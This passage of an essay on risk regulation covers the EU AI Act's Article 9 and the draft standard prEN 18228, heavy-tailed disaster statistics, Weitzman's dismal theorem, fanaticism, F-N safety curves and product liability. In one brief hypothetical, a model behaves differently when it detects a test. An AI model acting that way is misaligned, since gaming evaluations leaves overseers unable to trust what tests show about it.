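The provider then takes measures to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference. It should first eliminate or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, perhaps by retraining the model. It then adds controls for the remaining risk, such as a random check of low-ranked applications, and gives the employer information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information. The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic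 thresholds" defined in advance, though the Act lets the provider choose the thresholds.

Finally, Article 9(5) requires that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system be acceptable. In this respect it is stricter than the method behind the risk grid, where only the worst scenario counts. But Article 9 does not define "acceptable" or specify who makes that judgement.

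The draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), fills part of this gap. CEN and CENELEC submitted it to their members for comment in May 2026. Its introduction describes the method as "product-safety-focused risk management", and its scope excludes managing risks to the organisation itself. ISO 31000, which concerns organisational objectives, appears only in an informative annex. The draft instead takes some of its terms from the standard for medical devices and follows a sequence familiar from product law, in which a hazard leads through a risk scenario to a hazardous situation and then to harm.

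The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for what is acceptable "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider of the ranking software might allow shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women to differ by two percentage points, while a competitor might allow five. The general rule would allow both to conform, as long as they can justify their figures. The Commission's grid, by contrast, has the same thresholds for every product, such as 1 in 10,000 for a serious risk of death.

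There is a fair reason for leaving the level open, since one standard has to cover lifts, credit scoring and exam marking, and no single number would suit them all. The draft still requires the provider to take account of the "state of the art", meaning what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice. This need not include research still at an experimental stage. That limit is sensible for a mature technology, but much of what is known about the newest dangers of AI comes from recent experiments, so it may let a provider leave out the most relevant evidence.

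### The state of the standards

The Commission requested standards for AI from CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The furthest along is EN 18286, on quality management. The two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. It therefore gives a presumption of conformity for how a provider organises its work, but it does not determine whether a given risk is acceptable. The draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027.

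To save time, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure in October 2025. A draft that gets a positive result at the comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A critic of the open-ended acceptability criteria in prEN 18228 might therefore persuade the committee and still see the first edition appear unchanged. The European Commission then reviews a standard's substance for compatibility with the Act before citing it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

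The drafting committee, JTC 21, works largely out of public view. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the main concerns were the public's lack of access to the committee's agendas and minutes and the lack of transparency about its composition. She considered these issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights.

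The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standardisation bodies accountable, and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not clear the committee of the charge of secrecy.

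### Probability, severity and their combination

A provider estimating a risk has to interpret three words in the Act's definition. Gasiola and colleagues show that each word has several reasonable readings, and that the choice of reading can change the estimate.

The first problem with "probability" is deciding which event it refers to. Suppose that one conversation in ten million with a chatbot leads to a death. If the event is "this conversation causes a death", the probability is tiny, and the risk grid would rate it low. But with a billion conversations a year, about 100 people die, and the probability of at least one death in the year is practically 100%. The paper makes the same point about social media, where each post may do very little harm to a user's mental health while thousands of them do a lot. The product safety method avoids the question by measuring probability per item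 over the item's lifetime, but an online service has no obvious item.

A second problem is that some events are too rare to measure, or have never happened. One example from Gasiola and colleagues is the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon. They write that a frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, may put the probability of an unobserved event at zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and adjusts it to the evidence, so the result stays above zero. If the probability is zero, so is the risk, whatever the severity, which gives a provider who treats zero observed events as zero probability an incentive to collect as little data as possible. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing the interpretation that gives the most convenient result.

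This is a little unfair to frequentists, since a careful one would also report a confidence interval. If a test of *n* independent trials produces no harmful events, the upper 95% limit for the probability is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials the limit is still about 0.3%, which for a fatal harm is well within the grid's "serious" range. To bring the limit below 1 in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 clean trials. The paper mentions upper confidence limits as a cautious option. Requiring them would reverse the incentive, because a provider could then lower the estimate only by testing more. The paper does not recommend one reading for all cases, and suggests requiring estimates under several.

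"Severity" is even harder to measure when the harm is to a right. A leak of personal data may leave no visible damage, and two people may feel its effects very differently. Such harm also has no natural unit. Courts sometimes put a price on it, and an EU court awarded one man €400 after the Commission unlawfully transferred his data to a third country. But few people would accept a price for freedom of expression or the rule of law, and the Commission said in its impact assessment for the Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking harms instead. A court adds to such a ranking each time it decides that data protection outweighs the freedom to conduct a business in a particular case.

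A ranking is no use for multiplication, however, because it doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another. This matters for the most obvious reading of "combination", which is expected loss. Gasiola and colleagues call it expected risk and add it up over all possible events:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E and s(E) is its severity. Suppose a score above 100 makes a system high-risk. A harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 30% scores 300. A harm a thousand times as severe, with a probability of 1 in 20,000, scores 50, so it would not make the system high-risk. Gasiola and colleagues regard this as a blind spot, since a system that could do extreme harm may be placed in the lowest tier.

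The severity scale largely determines how serious the blind spot is. If the second harm were ten times worse again, it would score 500, well above the line. Expected risk reflects enormous losses better than the risk grid does, as the comparison between the folding chair and a billion deaths showed. But it fails to reflect them if the scale has a maximum, such as "very high" on a four-point scale for rights. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to using the mean also applies here.

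The paper argues that the Act follows a different, "severity-first" logic, in which a regulator first asks how bad the harm could be and estimates its probability only for systems above a certain severity. This order keeps rare but terrible harms under consideration and screens out frequent minor ones, whereas starting with probability would do the opposite. The paper's main evidence is Article 5, which prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. The ban does not depend on how likely any harm is. The paper also treats Annex III as a list of uses with severe effects, and Article 6(3) as a second stage at which a low probability of harm can take a system off the list.

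This reading fits the prohibitions well, as well as the new rule on safety components whose failure would endanger people. It fits Article 6(3) less well, because the conditions there are about influence on decisions. Severity also can't fully explain the lists, because the Act excludes military AI, and hardly anyone would call the possible harm from that minor. The main reason for the exclusion is that defence is a matter for the member states. Even if the reading is right, a severity-first approach offers only limited protection against rare, extreme harm. It ensures that someone looks at the probability of such a harm. If the estimate is very low, Gasiola and colleagues accept that the system may move to a lower tier, though they add that some regulation may still be justified.

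### The dispute over fixed categories

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers supports regulation by risk but argues that important parts of the Act do not follow that approach. Ebers's objections include that the Act lacks a proper analysis of risks against benefits and that it sorts systems into closed categories defined in advance. Ebers thinks much of this can be fixed in how the Act is implemented.

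The objection about benefits is partly right. Gasiola and colleagues find that the exceptions to the prohibitions reflect a weighing of benefits, and Article 7 requires the Commission to consider benefits when it changes Annex III. But the legislator or the Commission strikes this balance for a whole class of systems, and a provider cannot reopen it. Software that ranks job applicants is still high-risk even if it discriminates less than the recruiters it replaces, and Article 9 does not mention benefits.

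Closed categories have advantages over case-by-case assessment. The provider of ranking software can tell from Annex III that the software is high-risk, without estimating anything, and its competitors will reach the same answer. An authority can check the classification against the sales brochure. That leaves much less room for risk hacking, which is a danger where the Act lets companies assess their own risk. And if a right limits what companies and governments may do to a person, as some of the legal literature holds, then it is a mistake to let a large enough benefit or a low enough probability of harm justify crossing that limit.

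A list covers only the uses its drafters thought of, and changing it takes time. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, but adding a prohibition requires the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. The ban on intimate images made without consent came only after "nudification" apps had spread widely.

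## Rare events with very large losses

Ignoring very unlikely accidents matters little for most household products, because their accidents cause similar amounts of harm. Losses from epidemics and wars have heavy tails, meaning that a few rare events can account for much of the total. Much of the work on catastrophic risk starts from this difference.

### Heavy tails

Adult height has a thin tail. The tallest 1% of people are little more than 10% taller than average, so they account for barely more than 1% of everyone's combined height. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that American heights had a heavy tail but the same average of about 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would then be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

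The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest loss that counts, the probability of a loss larger than *x* is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

The exponent *a* determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare when *a* = 2, but only ten times as rare when *a* = 1, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

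For a above 1, the mean loss is am/(a − 1). The worst fraction *p* of events are those above the level m × p^(−1/a), and their mean follows from the same formula, with this level in place of m. Multiplying that mean by p and dividing by the overall mean gives their share of the total loss:

share = p^((a − 1)/a)

| Exponent a | Share of the worst 1% | Share of the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|
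| 3 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 28% |
| 1 or below | The mean is infinite | The mean is infinite |

The mean becomes infinite because the losses fall into infinitely many bands (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on), and the amount each band adds to the mean does not shrink. When a = 1, the losses in each band are ten times as large as in the band before and a tenth as likely, so every band adds the same amount. When a is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

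Past averages are a poor guide to such losses. Suppose an insurer has records of 100 losses from a Pareto distribution with a = 1.1 and a minimum of €1 million. The true mean is €11 million. But there is a 37% chance that the records include none of the worst 1% of losses, and in that case their average will typically be around €3.8 million. If the insurer then suffers a loss of about €530 million, which only one loss in 1,000 exceeds, the average rises by about €5 million. More data improves the estimate only slowly. More than a quarter of the mean comes from the worst one in a million losses, and a record of 100,000 losses has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

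Heavy tails often come from growth. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the growth rate of an epidemic can have a thin tail even though the number of deaths has a very heavy one. Suppose the growth rate has a thin tail, with probability e^(−*br*) of exceeding *r*. An outbreak growing at rate *r* reaches a size of e^(*rt*) after time *t*, and the probability that this size exceeds *x* is *x*^(−*b*/*t*). That is a Pareto distribution with *a* = *b*/*t*, so the longer an outbreak grows unchecked, the heavier the tail. The harm from a folding chair accident does not grow this way, because it is limited to the person who fell.

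### Deaths from epidemics and wars

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed roughly 1,000 people or more, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. By their middle estimates, the Black Death caused 39% of all the deaths, and adding the plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS brings the share to 82%.

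Cirillo and Taleb fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the roughly one-third of epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. The result corresponds to an exponent of a = 0.62, which would make the expected number of deaths infinite. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so they set an upper limit at the world population of 7.7 billion. Before fitting the curve, they transformed the data in a way that hardly changes the recorded death tolls but stretches the scale near the limit out to infinity. Converting the result back gave a finite mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic, over 40% more than the recorded average.

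Historical death tolls are rough, and estimates for the Spanish flu alone range from 17 million to 100 million. To test whether this matters, Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data in which each figure varied by up to 20% in either direction, and another 10,000 in which one to seven epidemics were missing. The exponent stayed below 1 throughout. But a 20% variation is small compared with the sixfold range for the Spanish flu, and neither test can make up for the small number of very large epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb estimate the inverse of the exponent at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. An inverse below 1 would mean a finite mean even without the upper limit, and 1 is little more than one standard error below their estimate. They acknowledge this possibility, but consider the sample average unreliable either way.

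The physicist Álvaro Corral disputed the shape of the curve in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). Corral found that a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail but a finite mean, fitted the same 72 epidemics well. Artificial data drawn from the log-normal also produced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. A statistical test favoured the log-normal over the Pareto distribution for the full data. The Pareto fitted about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. The estimated exponent also rose as Corral restricted the data to larger epidemics, as one would expect if the true curve were log-normal.

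Corral's criticism weakens the claim about infinite means, but it does not lower the expected death toll. With deaths capped at the 2020 world population, the log-normal curve with Corral's reported parameters has a mean of roughly 14 million deaths per epidemic, twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure and almost three times the recorded average. Under both curves, epidemics worse than any in the record account for a large part of the expected deaths.

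War deaths show a similar pattern. Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, the deadliest being the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. The 51 largest fit a Pareto distribution with a = 0.53. There were 19 large wars (more than about 26,600 battle deaths) between 1823 and 1939 but only five between 1940 and 2003, and some scholars see this "long peace" as evidence that war has become less likely. But when Clauset simulated wars with an unchanging underlying risk, he found a 62% chance of a period at least that long and that peaceful. The peace would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. We can therefore learn little about a risk with such a heavy tail from decades without a disaster, though this does not refute other evidence for a more peaceful world, such as changes in the international system. *On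 the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) likewise found no trend in 565 conflicts since AD 1, and estimated that the true mean number of deaths was at least 1.5 times the recorded mean.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman examined how heavy tails affect cost-benefit analysis, which weighs a policy's expected benefits against its costs. His main example is global warming, but the argument is general. It rests on three assumptions.

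- An extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. If consumption is C, the extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman considers η = 2 plausible. At that value, a society that loses 90% of its consumption values an extra unit 100 times as much as before.
- Future growth in consumption, measured as the logarithm of C, follows a distribution with a known shape but an unknown spread. The shape may be a normal bell curve.
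- People estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, *n*, and from a prior belief that does not rule out very large values. The strength of this belief is a number *k*.

If people knew the spread, the bell curve's thin tails would keep the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite. But when they average over all the spreads that their data allow, the bell curve becomes a Student's t-distribution. It looks almost the same in the middle, but in the tails the probability falls only as a power of the size of the shock, with an exponent of about n + k. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the size of the shock, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. For example, if n + k is 20 and η is 2, going from a ten-billionfold fall in consumption to a hundred-billionfold fall cuts the probability density by a factor of about seven but raises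 the value of the extra unit a hundredfold. The expected value of the extra unit is therefore infinite and, since η is above 1, so is the expected loss of welfare.

People would starve long before consumption fell ten-billionfold, so Weitzman adds a floor on consumption, below which society ceases to exist. The floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end, a quantity modelled on the "value of a statistical life" that governments use to decide, for example, whether a road barrier is worth its price. The floor is about 1% of present consumption if that value is 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. Under the dismal theorem, for any finite amount of data, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as society values its own survival ever more highly.

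An analyst can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail, since nothing in the real world is infinite. Weitzman agrees, but argues that the result then depends on where the cut is. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% of consumption raises the value of an extra unit of consumption at the floor from 10,000 to a million, and nobody has good evidence for either floor. The problem disappears only if something limits the total damage in advance, for instance because the danger affects just a small part of a society's wealth. Most consumer products meet that condition.

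William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted the mathematics but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions hold only in limited cases. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a draft for discussion, Nordhaus (2010) argued that the result depends on how averse people are to risk as well as on a heavy tail. In a simplified model where the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to C^k (this k is not Weitzman's), the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least k + 1. Nordhaus also argued that data from Antarctic ice cores limit the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 12°C, whereas Weitzman had assumed a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

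Nordhaus used output figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to estimate how heavy the tail of economic disasters is. The estimated exponent was about 4.2 for declines of more than roughly 15%, and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Nordhaus calculated that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would require an η of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

This evidence is useful for national disasters but less so for global ones. The data contain no worldwide collapse, and a record of fewer than 60 years would probably contain none even if the risk were considerable. The lower exponent for the worst declines also suggests a heavier tail further out, although the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) had already conceded that some of the technical criticism might be right, and that the chance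 of extreme warming might be 2% rather than 5%. But he defended the main idea by pointing out that standard climate models assume a simple damage formula fitted to small amounts of warming, and that other formulas fit equally well but give very different results for large amounts.

Nordhaus's objection about policy is harder to answer. The theorem concerns the size of the expected loss, but a decision depends on how much an available measure would reduce that loss. If no measure can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice between measures, however much they add to the expected loss. Nordhaus still concluded that analysts must stay alert to such events, and gave "robotic enslavement" as one possible example.

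### The charge of fanaticism

Another of Nordhaus's examples is an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. With the welfare function Weitzman uses, and no floor, society should pay even if the probability of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Philosophers call this attitude fanaticism. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, describes it as the view that one should make any finite sacrifice for a tiny probability of a gain, or to avoid a tiny probability of a loss, if enough is at stake.

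Arguments about human extinction can take this form. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a future civilisation could support at least 10^52 human lives. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 10^20 would save 10^30 lives in expectation, more than any ordinary good deed could. Critics of the expected-value approach object that it lets anyone who invents a sufficiently terrible scenario dictate every decision.

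This conclusion is hard to avoid without accepting another implausible one. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night. A theory is reckless if it recommends every trade, and therefore the final ticket over the first, and timid if it rejects a trade at some point, since that means forgoing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better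 than C. The paper shows that the same choice arises for losses.

One answer is to put a limit on value, so that at some point further years of life, or further deaths, make almost no difference. Expected value reasoning can avoid recklessness only with such a limit. A limit seems more plausible for gains than for harms. Perhaps the millionth year of happy life adds little, but it is hard to believe that the billionth victim of a disaster matters less than the first. The EU risk grid puts a very low limit of this kind on severity.

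Another response is to ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, which is in effect what happens in the bottom row of the grid. An analyst could then remove a danger from the calculation by dividing it into enough versions that each falls below the threshold, as with the folding chair's fatal fall. An objection to fanaticism also does not justify a threshold as high as the grid's. That threshold, one in a million over a product's lifetime, is around a thousand trillion times as high as the probability on the devil's last ticket.

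Some philosophers accept fanaticism because they consider the alternatives worse. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that anyone who rejects it must turn down attractive trade-offs and let choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that these arguments defeat only some moderate views, and that fanatics also face the remaining problems. Barrett compares the situation to classical mechanics, which works for ordinary objects at ordinary speeds but fails at the extremes.

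Tarsney takes a position between the two, on which reason requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. Tarsney also observes, more importantly for practice, that real decisions seldom involve a tiny probability on one side and certainty on the other. A voter's candidate may have a 50% chance of winning, which one vote changes very slightly. Similarly, the probability of a catastrophe may be substantial even if one person's work barely affects it. If a government can change that probability noticeably, it may not be fanatical for it to act. The charge of fanaticism is strongest when the probability remains minute under every policy and the case for acting rests entirely on the size of the stakes.

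### Safety rules that count large accidents

Regulators of chemical plants and aircraft treat large accidents differently from small ones, and they have not had to settle this debate to do so. For plants, they usually use the F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. This is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage and yearly frequencies instead of probabilities.

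A hypothetical chemical plant has two dangerous scenarios. A fire that kills 20 people is expected once in 100,000 years, and a burst tank that kills 200 is expected once in 5 million years. At N = 200, the curve shows only the frequency of the burst tank. At N = 20, it shows the combined frequency of both, about once in 98,000 years, because each kills at least 20 people.

A regulator can then draw a line on the graph and check whether the curve stays below it. The Dutch criterion for hazardous sites, as engineers usually state it, is the line F = 10⁻³/N² per year, starting at ten deaths.

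| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guide value per year | Deaths × frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

Because N is squared, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times as rare. The criterion is therefore stricter on large accidents than a criterion based on expected loss would be. In the invented plant, the burst tank causes a fifth as many expected deaths as the fire, but the curve is eight times as high as the line at 200 deaths and only four times as high at 20. A plant whose curve followed the line exactly would have a Pareto distribution with a = 2, so among its accidents with more than ten deaths, the worst 1% would cause about 10% of the deaths.

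Dutch authorities have generally treated the line as a guide value, which they may exceed if they give reasons. Since a 2024 planning law reform, the Netherlands seems to rely more on mapped hazard zones around sites and less on the calculated curve.

Britain's criterion is a single point. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, makes decisions. It extended to other industries an approach that began with nuclear power. The figure analysts usually cite from HSE's policy is one in 5,000 per year, the frequency above which an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable. The Dutch line is 500 times lower at 50 deaths, but the two figures have different functions. The British one marks the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable almost regardless of its benefits. Operators must still reduce risks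 that fall below it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

In practice, the British criterion has less force than it appears to. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with major accident sites, states that current policy is not to enforce risk reduction when the risk is "purely societally based". Under this policy, operators should take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and larger improvements may follow when old plant needs replacing. However, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes a principle that the judgement about gross disproportion should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The two are hard to reconcile. Presumably the possible number of deaths can strengthen the case for a measure that the risk to individuals already supports, but is not enough on its own for HSE to require one.

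Aviation uses a fixed target for each type of failure. Under the usual certification guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. Engineers derived this figure from a historical rate of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gives one in 10 million, and assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 separate ways to fail catastrophically. Dividing the one in 10 million equally among them gives one in a billion for each.

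The aviation budget accounts for the combined risk of many unlikely scenarios, which the EU product method does not. But its target does not scale with the size of the accident, and is the same for an aircraft with 50 passengers as for one with 500. Aviation therefore also has a highest severity class, though at a much higher level of harm than the grid's.

### Where the frequencies come from

Engineers estimate a rate as low as one accident in a billion flight hours by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating how often several would fail together. Counting accidents would take too long, because a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, and even a billion hours without an accident would not establish the rate with 95% confidence. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in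 the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If a fire could cut both sets of pipes, the failures are not independent and the true rate could be thousands of times higher, so assessors also have to look for shared causes.

Risk analysis for chemical plants works in much the same way. HSE publishes failure rates for equipment at major hazard sites and the frequencies of outside events, such as floods and aircraft crashes, that could cause a release. Its researchers updated the crash rates using records from 1990 to 2013. Valves leak and aircraft crash often enough for analysts to estimate how frequently they do so, even though the accident whose probability is being calculated may never have happened at any plant.

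These methods therefore work only over a limited range. Extending the Dutch line to a million deaths would permit one such accident every million billion years, about 70,000 times the age of the universe. Component data cannot support a frequency that low, and a mistake in the calculation would be far more likely than the accident.

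## Unforeseen hazards

All the methods described so far start from a hazard that somebody has already thought of. An assessor cannot write a harm scenario for a danger nobody knows about, and an engineer cannot count failures of a kind that has never occurred. Product law deals with this mainly by limiting what a company has to foresee. Researchers who study catastrophic risk try to estimate how much an analysis may have missed.

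### Whose foresight counts

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify its known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but the Act does not specify who has to know or foresee them. The word "reasonably" suggests that the standard is what a competent and careful provider of such a system would expect. A narrower test that counted only the provider's own knowledge would let a company reduce its duties by not looking for problems. Under a broader test that counted whatever anyone in the world could have worked out, almost every accident would seem foreseeable afterwards.

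The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, an employer might connect software that ranks job applicants to an AI agent that sends rejections before any recruiter has reviewed them. In the draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC added notes to the definition to explain that the behaviour of all types of relevant users counts and that misuse can be intentional.

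The provider must identify a foreseeable hazard even if it is very improbable, but can give it a low probability. The provider assigns no probability to a hazard that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, so that hazard does not affect the estimated risk.

The Act also requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The draft standard bases this on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and says it need not include experimental research. Suppose a laboratory finds in March that a certain type of model behaves differently when it detects a test. A provider who sells such a model in April, before anyone has repeated the experiment, could argue that the finding was not yet consolidated.

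That argument weakens with time, because providers have to keep evaluating risks after sale, and the draft has a chapter on collecting and reviewing new information. Once other laboratories confirmed the finding, the provider would have to deal with it. The delay matters little if the hazard causes small accidents first, but a great deal if the first accident is very large.

### The development risk defence

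Liability law, which determines who pays when a product causes harm rather than whether it may be sold, holds companies to a much higher standard of knowledge. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Under both, a manufacturer must pay, even if not at fault, for damage caused by a defective product. The new directive expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

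Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence.

The leading judgment on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), Case C-300/95, which concerned the 1985 directive. The British version of the defence referred to what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the wording in a way that conflicted with the directive. But the Court read the defence narrowly. It held manufacturers to the most advanced knowledge in any field, regardless of what they knew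 or what was customary in their industry, provided only that the knowledge was accessible when the product went into circulation.

According to Howells (1999), in *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, explained this limit by saying that a manufacturer need not know about the work of a brilliant Asian researcher who has published only in Chinese. Machine translation has made this example look dated, and a better one today would be unpublished results in a competitor's laboratory. The rule is unclear about a company's own unpublished findings. Read literally, it makes the manufacturer's actual knowledge irrelevant, but a court would be very unlikely to accept that a company could not discover a defect it had already discovered.

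Howells divides the growth of knowledge about a risk into five stages and compares liability for negligence with liability under the 1985 directive.

| Stage | Negligence | Directive, if the product is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has discovered the risk | Not liable | Not liable where the defence is available |
| Somebody has discovered it but not published | Not liable | Probably not liable |
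| Published, but only a minority of experts accept it | Not liable | Liable |
| Most experts accept it, and some disagree for valid reasons | Not liable | Liable |
| Generally recognised | Liable | Liable |

The "state of the art" in prEN 18228 corresponds to the last row, or perhaps the last two. A provider could therefore follow the draft standard, leave out a published but disputed finding, and still owe compensation if the finding turned out to be right, so companies have a financial reason to read the experimental literature even where the standard does not require it.

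The new directive makes the defence harder to use for software. Under the directive, the defence depends on knowledge at the time of sale or while the product was within the manufacturer's control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. In the preamble published by the Council of the EU, recital 52 mentions only the period of control, but recital 59 also mentions the time of sale. If a company sells an AI system in 2027, researchers publish a dangerous flaw in 2028 and the flaw injures someone in 2029, the defence will probably fail, as long as the company could still have updated the system.

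The defence is for hazards that nobody has yet thought of, so it also does not cover a known type of defect that is impossible to detect in a particular item. In an English case, 114 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The suppliers could not identify the infected bags, but according to Litigation Letter, both sides agreed that the suppliers had known at all relevant times that blood could carry the virus. The High Court ruled for the patients in 2001. By the same reasoning, a provider who knows that its chatbot occasionally gives dangerous medical advice could not use the defence just because it was unable to predict which conversations would be affected.

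When the defence succeeds, the victim bears the loss. The directive's preamble justifies the defence as a "fair apportionment of risk", but accepts that some member states may think it limits people's protection too much. They may keep existing laws that exclude it, and may introduce new ones for specific categories of products if the new laws are proportionate and in the public interest. Howells considers the defence unnecessary. A product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court can take the needs of an innovative industry into account when it applies that test.

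### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may restrict a product before scientists have established how dangerous it is. The EU treaties prescribe the principle only for the environment, but the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) treats it as a general one that also covers human, animal and plant health.

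The Commission allows precautionary measures only when someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. The authority must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. It may decide on a ban, a research project or no action. The Commission expressly distinguishes precaution from a search for zero risk.

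The burden of proof matters a great deal when a danger is poorly understood, because neither side can prove much about it. For most products, consumers or authorities must show that the product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so their makers must show that these products are safe. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an authority that relies on the principle may also require a producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but only case by case.

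Two cases about antibiotics established how much evidence an authority needs. Farmers used virginiamycin, made only by Pfizer, and bacitracin zinc, made by Alpharma among others, to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the EU withdrew permission for both because resistance to antibiotics might pass from animals to people. The companies asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban. According to the European Court of Justice's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999), the court's president refused because economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. The court upheld the ban in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) and in a parallel judgment that year in the Pfizer case.

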